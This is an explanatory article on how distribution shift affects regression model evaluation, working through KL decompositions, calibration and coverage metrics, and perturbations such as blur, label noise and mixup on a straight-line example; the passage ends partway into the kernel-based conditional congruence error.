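# Evaluating regression models under covariate, label and conditional shift

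## What can shift in a regression problem, and how it is measured

Regression is the task of predicting a number from an input, such as the price of a house from its floor plan or the number of people in a photograph from its pixels. In the photograph example, the input X is the image and the output Y, which machine-learning researchers also call the label, is the count. Young, Sinema and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Calibration*, train models on this task under the name COCO-People, with counts taken from the boxes that mark each person in a public image collection.

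A model that counts people in a photograph can return a point prediction, such as 7, or a predictive distribution, such as a 50% chance of 7 people, 20% each for 6 and 8, and 10% spread over other counts. The distribution also indicates how far off the 7 might be. Neural networks usually represent such a distribution by outputting its parameters. A network with a Gaussian output gives a mean and a variance for each image. A network with a Poisson output gives a single number that is both the mean and the variance, so when it predicts a mean of 40 people, the standard deviation is about 6, however clear the image is.

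Testers normally score a model on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. In use, the model also has to handle data from other conditions, such as new cameras, new streets or a different season. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that correct labels for such data often arrive late or never. Operators therefore monitor the inputs, but they cannot tell from a change in the inputs how it affects the model's performance. Measuring that effect requires reproducing the change on data with known labels.

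### Two ways to factor the joint distribution

Images and counts come in pairs, and the pairs follow a joint distribution P(X, Y). The rules of probability give two ways to write it as a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The input marginal P(X) is the distribution of images regardless of count, and the conditional distribution P(Y|X) is the distribution of the count given the image. The output marginal P(Y) is the distribution of counts over the whole collection, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of images with a given count.

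The standard types of shift differ in which factor of the joint distribution changes. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the test set has more night scenes, but a given scene still contains the same number of people. Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when the test set has more crowded photographs but crowded photographs look the same as before. Conditional shift is any change in P(Y|X).

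Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, defines covariate and label shift for both numerical and categorical outputs, and notes that covariate shift is also called population drift and label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift. Conditional shift is often called concept shift, but *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) reserves that term for cases where P(X) is unchanged. Other papers use it for any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes, which is more useful for test data in which several things change at once.

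Several things usually shift in a regression problem. Suppose every photograph shows either a market or a side street (X) and contains either 2 or 12 people (Y). In the training data, a fifth of the photographs show markets. A market has 12 people with probability 0.9, and a side street does with probability 0.1. The test data could differ in one of three ways. The share of markets could triple; the share of 12-person photographs could rise to 0.58 while P(X|Y) stays fixed; or the mix of scenes could stay the same while the probability that a market has 12 people falls to 0.5.

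| | Training | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets, among all photographs | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 12 people, among all photographs | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 12 people, given a market | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 12 people, given a side street | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A market, given 12 people | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| A market, given 2 people | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

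The output marginal P(Y) changes in every column because it is P(Y|X) averaged over the inputs. With more market scenes, for example, there are more counts of 12. P(Y) would stay the same only if the increases and decreases happened to cancel, or if the count did not depend on the scene. A tester therefore cannot set P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) independently, because P(X) and P(Y|X) together determine P(Y).

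In the label-shift column, P(Y|X) has also changed, though unintentionally. The probability of 12 people given a side street has risen from 0.10 to 0.30. Label shift is nearly always conditional shift too, and a model that had learned the training data perfectly would now be wrong.

The images alone are also not enough to tell the columns apart. A tester who sees the share of markets rise from 0.20 to 0.41, but has no counts, could be looking at a covariate shift that leaves the model's predictions correct or a label shift that makes them inaccurate. Real shifts may also combine the two. Tasche studies a label shift and a covariate shift that occur one after the other, and recalls his earlier result for categorical labels that knowing the new input marginal is not enough to determine which combination took place.

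### How far the data have moved

To put a number on such changes, statisticians often use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a test distribution P and a training distribution Q it is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's:

D(P‖Q) = E_P [ log (P / Q) ]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, and it is infinite when an event has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q.

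Its attraction here is a chain rule. Write both joint distributions as input marginal times conditional distribution. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the total falls into two pieces:

D(P(X,Y)‖Q(X,Y)) = D(P(X)‖Q(X)) + E_{x∼P(X)} [ D(P(Y|x)‖Q(Y|x)) ]

The input part compares the two sets of images. The conditional part compares the two distributions of counts for each image and averages over the test images. With natural logarithms, the input and conditional parts are 0.38 and 0 for the covariate shift in the table, 0 and 0.10 for the conditional shift, and 0.12 and 0.11 for the label shift. About half of the label shift is therefore a change in the relation between scene and count.

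The same total also splits into an output part and a part for P(X|Y). For the covariate shift, these are 0.23 and 0.15, which again add up to 0.38. *Lecture-19*, a set of notes from the Indian Institute of Science, uses the two expansions to prove that when P(Y|X) stays fixed, the output marginal can move at most as far as the input marginal. Here the output marginal moves by 0.23 and the input marginal by 0.38. Someone who monitors only the outputs will therefore underestimate how much the inputs have changed, and will notice nothing if the images change in a way that has no bearing on the count.

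Conditional shift is not well defined when the test images lie outside anything in the training data. If every training photograph shows daylight, there is no training distribution of counts given a night photograph, so the test distribution has nothing to be compared with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves that the usual measure of conditional shift can take any value where test inputs fall outside the region that training inputs cover. The claim that a severe change of inputs leaves P(Y|X) unchanged is then an assumption that no amount of training data can confirm.

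Chen and Xia compare the conditional distributions at paired inputs rather than at the same input. They compute an optimal transport plan from the training inputs to the test inputs, which mostly pairs each input with a near neighbour in the other set, and then average the distance between the two conditional distributions over those pairs. With a small penalty that makes the pairing unique, the measure is well defined even when the two sets of inputs do not overlap. However, because paired inputs differ, the measure can be positive even when the rule linking input to output has not changed, provided the output depends on the input. It is therefore better suited to estimating how much outputs differ between neighbouring inputs than to judging whether that rule has changed.

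### Two kinds of mismatch

These quantities measure train-test mismatch, which is how far the test data differ from the training data. They don't involve a model, so they are the same however well a model predicts. Model-test mismatch is how far the model's predictive distributions differ from the conditional distributions in the test data, and its definition doesn't involve the training data.

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, keep the two apart. They split the total shift into a covariate part and a concept part, by a version of the chain rule, and define test error separately, as the divergence between the test data's P(Y|X) and the model's. Young and colleagues write the same idea for any distance ρ between distributions, with f(x) for the model's predictive distribution at input x:

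mismatch = E_x [ ρ( f(x), P(Y|X = x) ) ]

For a model that has learned the market-and-street training data exactly, the train-test mismatch under the covariate shift is 0.38. The model-test mismatch is zero, because the test data only contain more markets and the model still gives the right probabilities for every photograph. Under the conditional shift, both mismatches are 0.10. The model-test mismatch of a perfectly trained model equals the conditional part of the chain rule, which is why people easily confuse the two.

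They can differ when the model is imperfect. Suppose another model is right about side streets but predicts 12 people in markets with a probability of only 0.5, when the true probability is 0.9. Its average mismatch (again by KL divergence) is 0.07 on data like the training set. Under the covariate shift it triples to 0.22, although neither the model nor the relation between scene and count has changed, because markets, where the model was already wrong, have become more common. Under the conditional shift, markets really do have 12 people half the time, so the mismatch drops to zero even though the data have moved away from the training set.

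Conditional shift causes error that no single model can avoid. Federici and colleagues prove that the sum of training error and test error is at least I / (1 − α). Here I is the amount of concept shift, measured as the information the output gives, once the input is known, about whether an example came from the training or the test data, and α is the smaller of the two datasets' shares in the combined pool. With equal shares, the lower bound for the thinned-out markets is 0.04. A model fitted exactly to the training data has an error of 0 there and 0.10 on the test set. A model that predicts a probability of 0.7 for crowded markets, between the training and test values, reaches the lower bound but has some error on both datasets. Covariate shift alone imposes no such bound, so in principle it need not increase a model's error.

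A large shift in the inputs need not mean a worse score. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) evaluates TabPFN, a network that classifies rows of tables, and labels a shift harmful only if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, the margin that sampling noise could plausibly produce with 1,280 test examples. On the Adult Income dataset, the inputs shift substantially and accuracy rises. This is a classification result, and accuracy can rise just because the new cases are easier, so it doesn't show that the model fits them better. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a score for input shift in tissue images as "unsigned" because a different scanner or stain raises it whether or not the model gets worse at classifying tumours.

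### Four metrics

Model-test mismatch is hard to compute directly because a test set rarely contains the same photograph twice with different counts. Testers therefore use scores that require only one observed output per input instead.

The oldest is the root mean squared error (RMSE), where ŷ is the point prediction, usually the mean of the predictive distribution:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² )

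The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error over the test examples. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 people give an RMSE of √(18/3), or about 2.4, with the error of 4 contributing 16 of the 18. RMSE does not depend on the spread of the predictive distribution. It also cannot always reach zero. Even the perfect model of markets and streets has an RMSE of 3, because counts in both kinds of scene have a standard deviation of 3 around their mean.

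The negative log-likelihood (NLL) does use the whole distribution. It averages, over test examples, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the output that actually occurred (or the probability density, for continuous outputs):

NLL = −(1/n) Σ log f(xᵢ)(yᵢ)

If the model assigns probabilities 0.5 and 0.05 to the true counts of two photographs, the NLL is (0.69 + 3.00)/2, about 1.84. On average, the NLL equals the mismatch between the model and the test data, measured by KL divergence, plus a term for the randomness of the outputs. The second term depends only on the data, and it can change under shift. When the markets thin out, the NLL of the perfectly trained model rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Of that rise of roughly 0.18, 0.10 comes from mismatch. The rest would remain even after retraining on the new data, because a fifty-fifty outcome is harder to predict than a nine-in-ten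 one.

Young and colleagues point out that the NLL has no fixed lower limit for continuous outputs, because a density can exceed 1, so its value alone doesn't show how close a model is to perfect. The NLL is also very sensitive to outliers. On a set of face photographs labelled with ages, one of their models gave some true ages a probability of zero, which left the NLL undefined at those points.

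Calibration asks for something different: that events with a stated probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, turned this into a score for regression. Let Fᵢ be the model's cumulative distribution for example i, so that Fᵢ(y) is the probability it gives to outputs of y or less. Choose m probability levels p₁ to pₘ. For each level pⱼ, find the share p̂ⱼ of test examples with Fᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ pⱼ, which in a calibrated model should be pⱼ itself. Then add up the squared gaps, with weights wⱼ:

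ECE = Σⱼ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²

Kuleshov and colleagues call this the calibration error, though it is now commonly called the expected calibration error (ECE). If only 80 of 100 outputs fall below the model's 95% quantile, that level contributes (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225. The original experiments set every weight to 1, so the score grows with the number of levels. Young and colleagues also allow exponents other than 2, including 1, which gives the absolute gap. Two ECE values are therefore comparable only if both the levels and the exponent match.

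The ECE computes each share p̂ⱼ over all the test examples, so a model's errors can cancel out if it predicts too high on some photographs and too low on others. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that even a forecast that ignores the input and always returns the overall distribution P(Y) is calibrated. They therefore also want forecasts to be sharp, meaning that the predictive distributions should have small variance.

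The formula also assumes that the values Fᵢ(yᵢ) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is impossible when the outputs are whole-number counts. In the market-and-street collection, the perfect model has Fᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ 0.5 for only 2% of training photographs, while an even spread would give 50%. Young and colleagues found the same bias in simulations with correctly specified Poisson and other count models. A nonzero ECE on a counting task is therefore weak evidence against a model.

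Interval coverage, the simplest of the four, is the share of test outputs that fall inside the model's prediction intervals. If 81 of 100 counts lie inside the 90% intervals, coverage is 81%, nine points short. Coverage also pools over the test set, so it can hide poor intervals for some kinds of input. Suppose the 90% intervals contain every side-street count but only half of the market counts. If a fifth of the photographs show markets, coverage is 0.8 + 0.1 = 90%, as intended. If the share of markets triples, coverage falls to 70%, even though P(Y|X) has not changed. A tester might report that the relation between scene and count had changed, when the market intervals had contained too few of the counts from the start.

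Young and colleagues propose the conditional congruence error (CCE), a kernel-based estimate of model-test mismatch at each input, partly to get around this pooling.

### Turning up the severity

A single shifted test set gives only one number, and it is hard to judge whether that number is large. A sweep addresses this by evaluating the same trained model on a series of test sets with increasingly strong perturbations.

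1. Train the model once and freeze it. No later step may adjust its parameters, or the curve will mix the effect of the shift with the effect of retraining.
2. Score it on the untouched test set, which gives the value at severity zero.
3. Pick a perturbation with a severity setting. Young and colleagues use blur on the images, random noise on the counts, and mixup, which replaces two examples by a weighted average of their images and of their counts.
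4. Perturb the test set at each level of severity, run the frozen model on the result, and recompute every metric. Labels are available throughout, which is the advantage over waiting for a shift in deployment.
5. Repeat with fresh random draws, and plot the mean and spread of each metric against severity. Young and colleagues run five trials per setting.

The choice of perturbation matters because, as Leest and colleagues point out, the same observed shift can come from a change in the population or a fault in the data pipeline. For a model that counts people in street photographs, dimmer images may mean that people now go out at night, or that the lens is dirty. A dirty lens degrades the image without changing the number of people in the street, so the distribution of the count given the image may change differently than it would if people went out at night. A sweep imitates only one such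 mechanism, so its error curve is not evidence about the others.

A sweep over perturbation strengths can test either models or a metric, and published curves don't always make clear which. Researchers who compare how fast different models deteriorate assume that the metric is reliable. Those testing a metric assume instead that a stronger perturbation makes the model fit worse, and check that the metric rises with it. Young and colleagues use their sweeps to test whether the CCE tracks a growing misalignment.

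Much depends on that assumption, because a score that measured only train-test mismatch, regardless of the model, would rise just as smoothly as the images grew blurrier. To distinguish such a score from a measure of fit, the tester needs at least one shift that changes the data but leaves the model correct, and must check that the score stays flat under it. Nobody knows the true P(Y|X) for photographs, so identifying such a shift with certainty requires data generated from a known formula.

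## A straight-line example in which every shift can be calculated

Young and colleagues illustrate a weakness of the ECE with a formula simple enough to work through by hand. The input X and the noise ε are independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output is Y = 3X + ε. The true P(Y|X) is therefore N(3x, 1), where the second number is the variance. At X = 2, for example, the output averages 6 and falls between 4 and 8 about 95% of the time. The marginal P(Y) is N(0, 10), because 3X contributes a variance of 9 and the noise contributes 1.

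Two frozen models make predictions on these data. The correct model returns N(3x, 1). The input-blind model returns N(0, 10) whatever x is. For any model that predicts a normal distribution with mean m(x) and constant variance s², the NLL depends on the data only through the average squared error:

NLL = ½ ln(2πs²) + (squared error) / (2s²)

The 90% prediction interval is m(x) ± 1.645s. The model-test mismatch, measured by KL divergence, also has a closed form. Let v be the true variance of Y given x, and b² the average squared distance between the true conditional mean and the model's mean:

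mismatch = ½ [ ln(s²/v) + (v + b²)/s² − 1 ]

On clean data, the correct model has a squared error of 1, an NLL of 1.42 and a mismatch of zero. The blind model has a squared error of 10, an NLL of 2.57 and a mismatch of ½ ln 10, or 1.15, which equals the gap between the two NLLs. But the blind model's 90% interval, from −5.2 to 5.2, contains 90% of the outputs, and the same holds at every other probability level, so its ECE, like the correct model's, is zero apart from sampling error. Young and colleagues plot this near-perfect calibration next to samples that clearly miss the line.

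### Moving the inputs

For a pure covariate shift, let the test inputs have mean 1 instead of 0 and keep the rule Y = 3X + ε. The correct model's error is ε at every x, so none of its scores change.

The outputs now follow N(3, 10), so the blind model's squared error rises from 10 to 10 + 3² = 19, its coverage falls to 75%, and its mismatch grows from 1.15 to 1.60. The model was already least accurate at inputs far from zero, and the shift makes those inputs more common, as happened with the earlier model that was wrong about markets. Halving the standard deviation of the inputs instead makes such inputs rarer and lowers the squared error to 3.25.

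Covariate shift leaves the correct model's score unchanged only because the model is right at every input. A neural network trained on inputs between −3 and 3 might follow the line there but bend away from it at 5. If a pure covariate shift then worsened its score, the cause would be a real fault in the network, at inputs that were rare in the original test set.

### Adding noise to the inputs

Now add independent noise U with variance 1 to every test input and keep the labels. The model sees X′ = X + U, and the recorded output is still the Y that belonged to X. This looks like a change to the inputs alone, but it also changes the conditional distribution. X′ has variance 2 and its covariance with Y is still 3, so the rules for jointly normal variables give:

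slope of Y on X′ = 3/2 = 1.5

variance of Y given X′ = 10 − 3²/2 = 5.5

The slope halves because a large X′ is usually large partly by chance. When X′ is 2, the original X averages only 1, so Y averages 3. The correct model still predicts 6, with a standard deviation of 1.

The model's error is now Y − 3X′ = ε − 3U, which has variance 1 + 9 = 10. The 90% interval extends only 1.645/√10 ≈ 0.52 standard deviations of that error to either side, so coverage falls to about 40%. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that input noise of variance σ² adds σ² times the sum of the squared slopes to a linear model's squared error. The paper uses this rule to analyse training on noisy inputs, but the algebra is the same for a frozen model on noisy test data.

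Of the squared error of 10, 5.5 is now unavoidable, since even the best possible model for these data, N(1.5x′, 5.5), would have it. The other 4.5 comes from using the old slope. With noise of variance 4, the frozen model's squared error is 37, while the best achievable is 8.2. A steeply rising error curve therefore reflects both lost information and a slope that no longer fits, and the slope soon accounts for most of the error.

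The blind model's scores do not change, since its predictions and the labels are the same as before. It now ties with the correct model on squared error, at 10 each, and has a lower NLL (2.57 against 5.92). Ranking models by how slowly they deteriorate would put the blind model first. Its fit even improves as measured by KL divergence, which falls from 1.15 to 0.30 because the noisy inputs contain less of the information that it fails to use.

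### Is blur a covariate shift?

Blurring a photograph and keeping its label resembles adding U to X. One sharp photograph may show five people on a bench and another six, yet after heavy blurring the two look almost the same, so the distribution of the count given the blurred picture is wider than that given either sharp one. Blur does perturb P(X), as Young and colleagues say, but it usually changes P(Y|X) as well.

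The analogy is inexact because blur is a fixed operation, which one could reverse if the pixel values had unlimited precision. Blur would still change the relation between pixels and counts. A soft, grey picture in the training set might be a sharp photograph of an empty square in fog, while nearly the same pixels in the blurred test set might come from a square with people in it.

Testers have a reasonable case for calling blur a covariate shift, because five people sat on the bench and five is still the right answer after the file is blurred. This convention is common in image classification. *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes inputs under covariate shift as having "superficial variations that do not affect the target label", and counts corrupted copies of a standard image collection as an example. The convention matters less in classification, because a moderately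 blurred picture of a cat still almost certainly shows a cat. In regression, it hides the fact that a model predicting a whole distribution should widen it when the picture becomes harder to read.

*C-Mixup* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the strict definition, with P(Y|X) fixed. Part of its theory also offers a way to reconcile the two views, by treating an image as a noisy measurement, x = z + ξ, of a true feature z on which the label depends. If Z is the scene and X is the picture, blur changes P(Y|X) but not P(Y|Z). The defence is therefore correct about the scene, but the model receives only the picture.

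Keeping the true counts is therefore right for finding out how well a model will count through a dirty lens. The resulting errors are real, but no model could avoid all of them, and they are not evidence of how the model copes with covariate shift in the strict sense.

### Changing the labels

The simplest change to the outputs is to add 2 to every label. The inputs stay the same, and P(Y|X) becomes N(3x + 2, 1). The correct model is now 2 too low everywhere, so its squared error is 1 + 2² = 5 and its coverage falls to 36%. This is a conditional shift, because the same input now goes with a different output. The output marginal also moves, from N(0, 10) to N(2, 10), so a tester might mistake the change for a label shift. Adding random noise to the labels is also a conditional shift, though Young and colleagues describe it as a perturbation of P(Y).

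A strict label shift of 2 produces the same output marginal but keeps P(X|Y) fixed. In the original data, the input given an output y follows N(0.3y, 0.1). If the outputs rise by 2 on average, the inputs that go with them rise by 0.6. Along the line, an input rise of 0.6 accounts for 1.8 of the 2 units, which leaves 0.2:

P(Y|X) = N(3x + 0.2, 1)

The correct model's squared error is now 1 + 0.2² = 1.04, and its coverage is about 89%. Its performance barely drops, although the labels have moved exactly as far as before.

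The chain rule for KL divergence accounts for the difference. Under the strict label shift, the joint distribution moves by 0.20, with 0.18 in the inputs and 0.02 in P(Y|X). When the tester adds 2 to every label, the joint distribution moves by 2.00, all of it in P(Y|X). The blind model has a squared error of 14 and coverage of 83% in both cases, because its scores depend only on P(Y).

Label noise can also make a model fit better. An overcautious model, N(3x, 4), has the right line but a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, so its 90% intervals contain 99.9% of the outputs on clean data. Adding independent N(0, 3) noise to every label changes the true conditional distribution to N(3x, 4). The model now matches this distribution exactly, so its coverage is 90% and its ECE and mismatch are both zero.

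The model's squared error has still risen from 1 to 4 and its NLL from 1.74 to 2.11, because noisier outputs are harder to predict even with the right distribution. A tester who assumed that more label noise always means a worse fit would take both increases as confirmation and would fault any metric that correctly reported an improvement.

### Mixing pairs of examples

Mixup averages pairs of examples, with weight λ on the first and 1 − λ on the second:

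x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced *mixup* as a way to create extra training data for classifiers. It rests on the assumption that an input halfway between two others should have an output halfway between theirs, which is true on a straight line. With λ = ½, the mixed output is 3x̃ plus the average of two independent noise terms. The conditional mean is still 3x̃, but averaging halves the noise variance, so P(Y|X) becomes N(3x, ½). The variance of the inputs also falls from 1 to ½.

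The previously correct model therefore now has twice the variance it should. Its mismatch rises from 0 to about 0.10, and its 90% intervals now contain 98% of the outputs. Its squared error falls from 1 to 0.5 and its NLL from 1.42 to 1.17, so both scores improve even though the fit has become worse.

The effect holds for other weights too. Hanselle and colleagues show that for a linear model fitted by least squares, mixup multiplies the squared error by the average of 1 − 2λ(1 − λ) over the weights and leaves the best-fitting line unchanged. With λ = ½, the factor is one half. On straight-line data, a correct model's squared error would fall steadily as mixing increased from none to equal weights.

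Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SNR-ST-Mix*, derive the same noise averaging for gene activity data from different spots in a tissue sample, where the mixed variance is λ²Σ₁ + (1 − λ)²Σ₂ for noise covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂. They consider the averaging a benefit, and it may well be one for training, since less noisy targets make the underlying pattern easier to learn. But it distorts a test of predictive distributions, because the width of the distribution is part of what the test should measure.

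The table gives every result for the straight line. The ECE is calculated for an unlimited test set, using squared gaps at the nine probability levels from 0.1 to 0.9, each with a weight of 1.

| Test data | Model | Squared error | NLL | 90% coverage | ECE | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct | 1 | 1.42 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| | Blind | 10 | 2.57 | 90% | 0 | 1.15 |
| | Overcautious | 1 | 1.74 | 99.9% | 0.13 | 0.32 |
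| Input mean raised by 1 | Correct | 1 | 1.42 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| | Blind | 19 | 3.02 | 75% | 0.73 | 1.60 |
| Input noise, variance 1 | Correct | 10 | 5.92 | 40% | 0.24 | 3.65 |
| | Blind | 10 | 2.57 | 90% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 added to every label | Correct | 5 | 3.42 | 36% | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| | Blind | 14 | 2.77 | 83% | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| Strict label shift of 2 | Correct | 1.04 | 1.44 | 89% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
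| | Blind | 14 | 2.77 | 83% | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| Label noise, variance 3 | Correct | 4 | 2.92 | 59% | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| | Blind | 13 | 2.72 | 85% | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| | Overcautious | 4 | 2.11 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Mixup, weight ½ | Correct | 0.5 | 1.17 | 98% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| | Blind | 5 | 2.32 | 98% | 0.04 | 1.25 |

The ECE is much more sensitive to errors in one direction than to errors that scatter in both. Input noise gives the correct model the largest mismatch in the table, 3.65, but an ECE of only 0.24, because its predictions are too high about as often as they are too low. Adding 2 to every label causes a smaller mismatch by KL divergence but an ECE almost nine times as large. Under mixup, the two models have the same ECE and the same coverage, even though one has the right line and the other ignores the input.

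### When the line is a curve

Mixup kept the conditional mean in place only because the relation was a straight line. If y = x² without noise, the inputs 1 and 3 have outputs 1 and 9, so mixing them equally gives an example with input 2 and label 5. The true value at 2 is 4, so a model that correctly predicts 4 has a measured error of 1 on this test example.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, treat this gap between the mixed label and the true value as label noise that mixup itself creates. For a function that curves upwards everywhere by at least an amount ρ (its second derivative, in one dimension), they give a lower bound:

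gap ≥ (ρ/2) · λ(1 − λ) · (x₁ − x₂)²

For x², ρ is 2 and the bound is exact: ¼ · 2² = 1. The gap grows with the square of the distance between the two inputs, so a few distant pairs account for most of the total gap.

To calculate the effect on a whole test set, let X be standard normal again, with Y = X² plus noise of variance 1, and mix random pairs equally. The mixed label equals x̃², plus the square of half the distance between the two inputs, plus the averaged noise. The squared half-distance has mean ½ and variance ½, and the averaged noise adds another ½ to the variance. The new conditional distribution therefore has mean x² + ½ and variance 1. The variance is the same as before mixing, by coincidence, but the labels are now half a unit too high on average. For a model that predicts N(x², 1), the truth for unmixed data, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.25, whereas the same operation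 halved it on the straight line.

So whether a mixup perturbation raises or lowers the score depends on the shape of the relation. With photographs, nobody knows that shape, and the mixed label may also not match what the picture shows. If a tester superimposes a photograph of 2 people on one of 12, the result contains 14 faint figures, but the mixed label is 7. That label could be defended as a convention, but training on ordinary photographs doesn't teach a model to follow it.

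Later work found that mixup often produces poor labels in regression, although the formula is easy to apply and Zhang and colleagues called the extension "straightforward". Yao and colleagues say that it can produce "arbitrarily incorrect labels" and illustrate this with a task in which the model must predict how far an object has turned from its standard position. Of three randomly chosen pairs of images, only one gave a sensible picture and angle when mixed. *RC-Mixup* (2024) also objects that two distant examples can have labels that differ by any amount, so an intermediate label can be far from the actual one.

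Training experiments partly support the concern. On measurements from airfoil blades, Yao and colleagues found that training with mixup raised the RMSE on ordinary test data from 2.901 to 3.730, about 29%. On air pollution data, mixup lowered the error slightly, from 0.537 to 0.528, and on three other datasets it made almost no difference. In *Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression*, Kaufman and Azencot (2025) describe mixup's record in regression as "inconsistent".

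Studies can report opposite results even on the same dataset. On SkillCraft, which concerns players' reaction times, Yao and colleagues report that mixup lowered the error in the worst-predicted group from 10.182 to 9.206. Kaufman and Azencot, who took the figures for earlier methods from other papers, report that mixup raised it from 7.906 to 9.834. The errors without mixup also differ, so the set-ups were probably not the same.

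Liu and colleagues found a subtler drawback of mixup in image classification. When they trained networks with mixup for a very long time, accuracy on test images first improved and then declined. This decline did not occur in networks trained without mixup. On the CIFAR-10 image collection, it began after about 200 passes through the data. They explain the decline with a least-squares regression model that first learns the true pattern and later fits the errors in the mixed labels. The networks in the experiments predicted classes rather than numbers, so the results support the explanation for regression only indirectly.

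These experiments show that wrong labels can be frequent enough to harm a model trained on them, but none of the experiments used mixup to build a test set. In a test set, the same labels would worsen the score of a model that has learned the right relation, and the tester would have no second set of labels to check them against.

Several groups have tried to choose better pairs. In C-Mixup, Yao and colleagues pair examples with a probability that falls as the squared difference between their labels grows. This reduced the airfoil error to 2.717, below the error without mixing. On the curve x², the method would rarely combine inputs 1 and 3, whose labels are 1 and 9. But it would often combine −2 and 2, which share the label 4, and mixing them equally would give input 0 the label 4, when its true value is 0. The corresponding part of Yao and colleagues' theory excludes this case by assuming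 that the output always rises or always falls with the relevant feature. Their method helps where that assumption is roughly true.

Yu and colleagues add a second condition by mixing a spot in the tissue only with its nearest neighbours and, among those, favouring spots with similar gene activity. Kaufman and Azencot fit a curved surface to nearby examples, inputs and outputs together, and sample new points from it instead of averaging pairs. This gave an RMSE of 1.455 on the airfoil data. A tester could use either idea to get more plausible mixed examples, but closer pairs produce a smaller shift, so the perturbation would lose much of its purpose.

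The strength of mixing is also a choice. Pinto and colleagues note that when classifiers train only on mixed examples, the settings that work best usually put nearly all the weight on one example in each pair, so it changes only slightly. Their own classifiers, which also trained on the unmixed examples, did best with weights near one half. That success doesn't make the mixed labels correct in a regression test set. On the curve x², the gap for inputs 1 and 3 is largest at a weight of one half, where it is 1, and falls to 0.19 at λ = 0.95.

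### Cleaner ways to build each shift

A tester who wants a pure covariate shift can resample the existing test pairs by their inputs. Give each pair a weight that depends only on x, namely the wanted density of inputs divided by the present one, and draw pairs in proportion to the weights. Every input keeps its own label, so P(Y|X) stays the same, even if nobody knows what it is. To move the inputs in the straight-line example from mean 0 to mean 1, the weight is:

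w(x) = exp(x − ½)

The weight must depend only on the input. If a tester selects photographs by a timestamp in the file's metadata that isn't visible in the picture, two identical-looking pictures could have different chances of selection, and P(Y|X) could change. Selecting by measured brightness avoids this, because brightness is a function of the pixels.

Resampling also reduces precision, because a few pairs with large weights come to dominate. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. With 1,000 test pairs, moving the mean by 1 leaves an effective sample size of about 370, and moving it by 2 leaves about 18. Resampling can't create inputs that the test set lacks, so it suits moderate shifts but can't replace tests on blurred images or images from a new camera.

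For a strict label shift, the weights depend only on y. Moving the output mean from 0 to 2 requires a weight of exp(0.2y − 0.2), which leaves an effective sample of about 670 out of 1,000. Weighting keeps each output paired with its inputs, so P(X|Y) is unchanged. But P(Y|X) changes by the 0.2 calculated earlier, so even a perfectly trained model can be expected to lose a little accuracy.

To create a conditional shift, the tester keeps the inputs and replaces each output y with y + h(x), where h is a known function. P(X) stays the same, and the tester knows exactly how P(Y|X) changed. The correct model's squared error rises by the average of h(x)², and its mismatch rises by half that amount. Adding 2 to every label is the special case h(x) = 2.

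A more revealing choice is h(x) = −6x, which turns the line Y = 3X + ε into Y = −3X + ε. The inputs still follow N(0, 1) and the outputs N(0, 10), so both marginals are unchanged. The correct model's squared error rises from 1 to 37, its coverage drops to 21% and its mismatch reaches 18. The blind model's scores do not change, including its perfect ECE. Monitoring the inputs and outputs separately would also miss the shift, even though the relation between them has reversed.

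The same construction works on photographs. A tester could add one person to the recorded count only for pictures above a certain brightness. The tester would then know exactly how large the change is and which pictures it affects, even without knowing the original P(Y|X). An imperfect model could still fit better after the change, as the overcautious model did.

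## How the conditional congruence error is computed

Pooled scores miss a reversal from Y = 3X + ε to Y = −3X + ε, so detecting it requires comparing predictions with outputs at each input. A test set rarely has several outputs for the same input, so Young and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar output distributions and estimate P(Y|X = x) from all the test examples whose inputs resemble x. They make one estimate from the observed outputs and another from outputs drawn from the model. The conditional congruence error (CCE) at x is the distance between the two estimates.

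### From similarity scores to a distance between distributions

A kernel is a function that takes two objects and returns a number for how alike they are. It must be symmetric, and it must equal the inner product of some list of features of the two objects, though the list may be infinitely long and nobody has to write it down. For outputs, Young and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel:

k(y, y′) = exp(−γ(y − y′)²)

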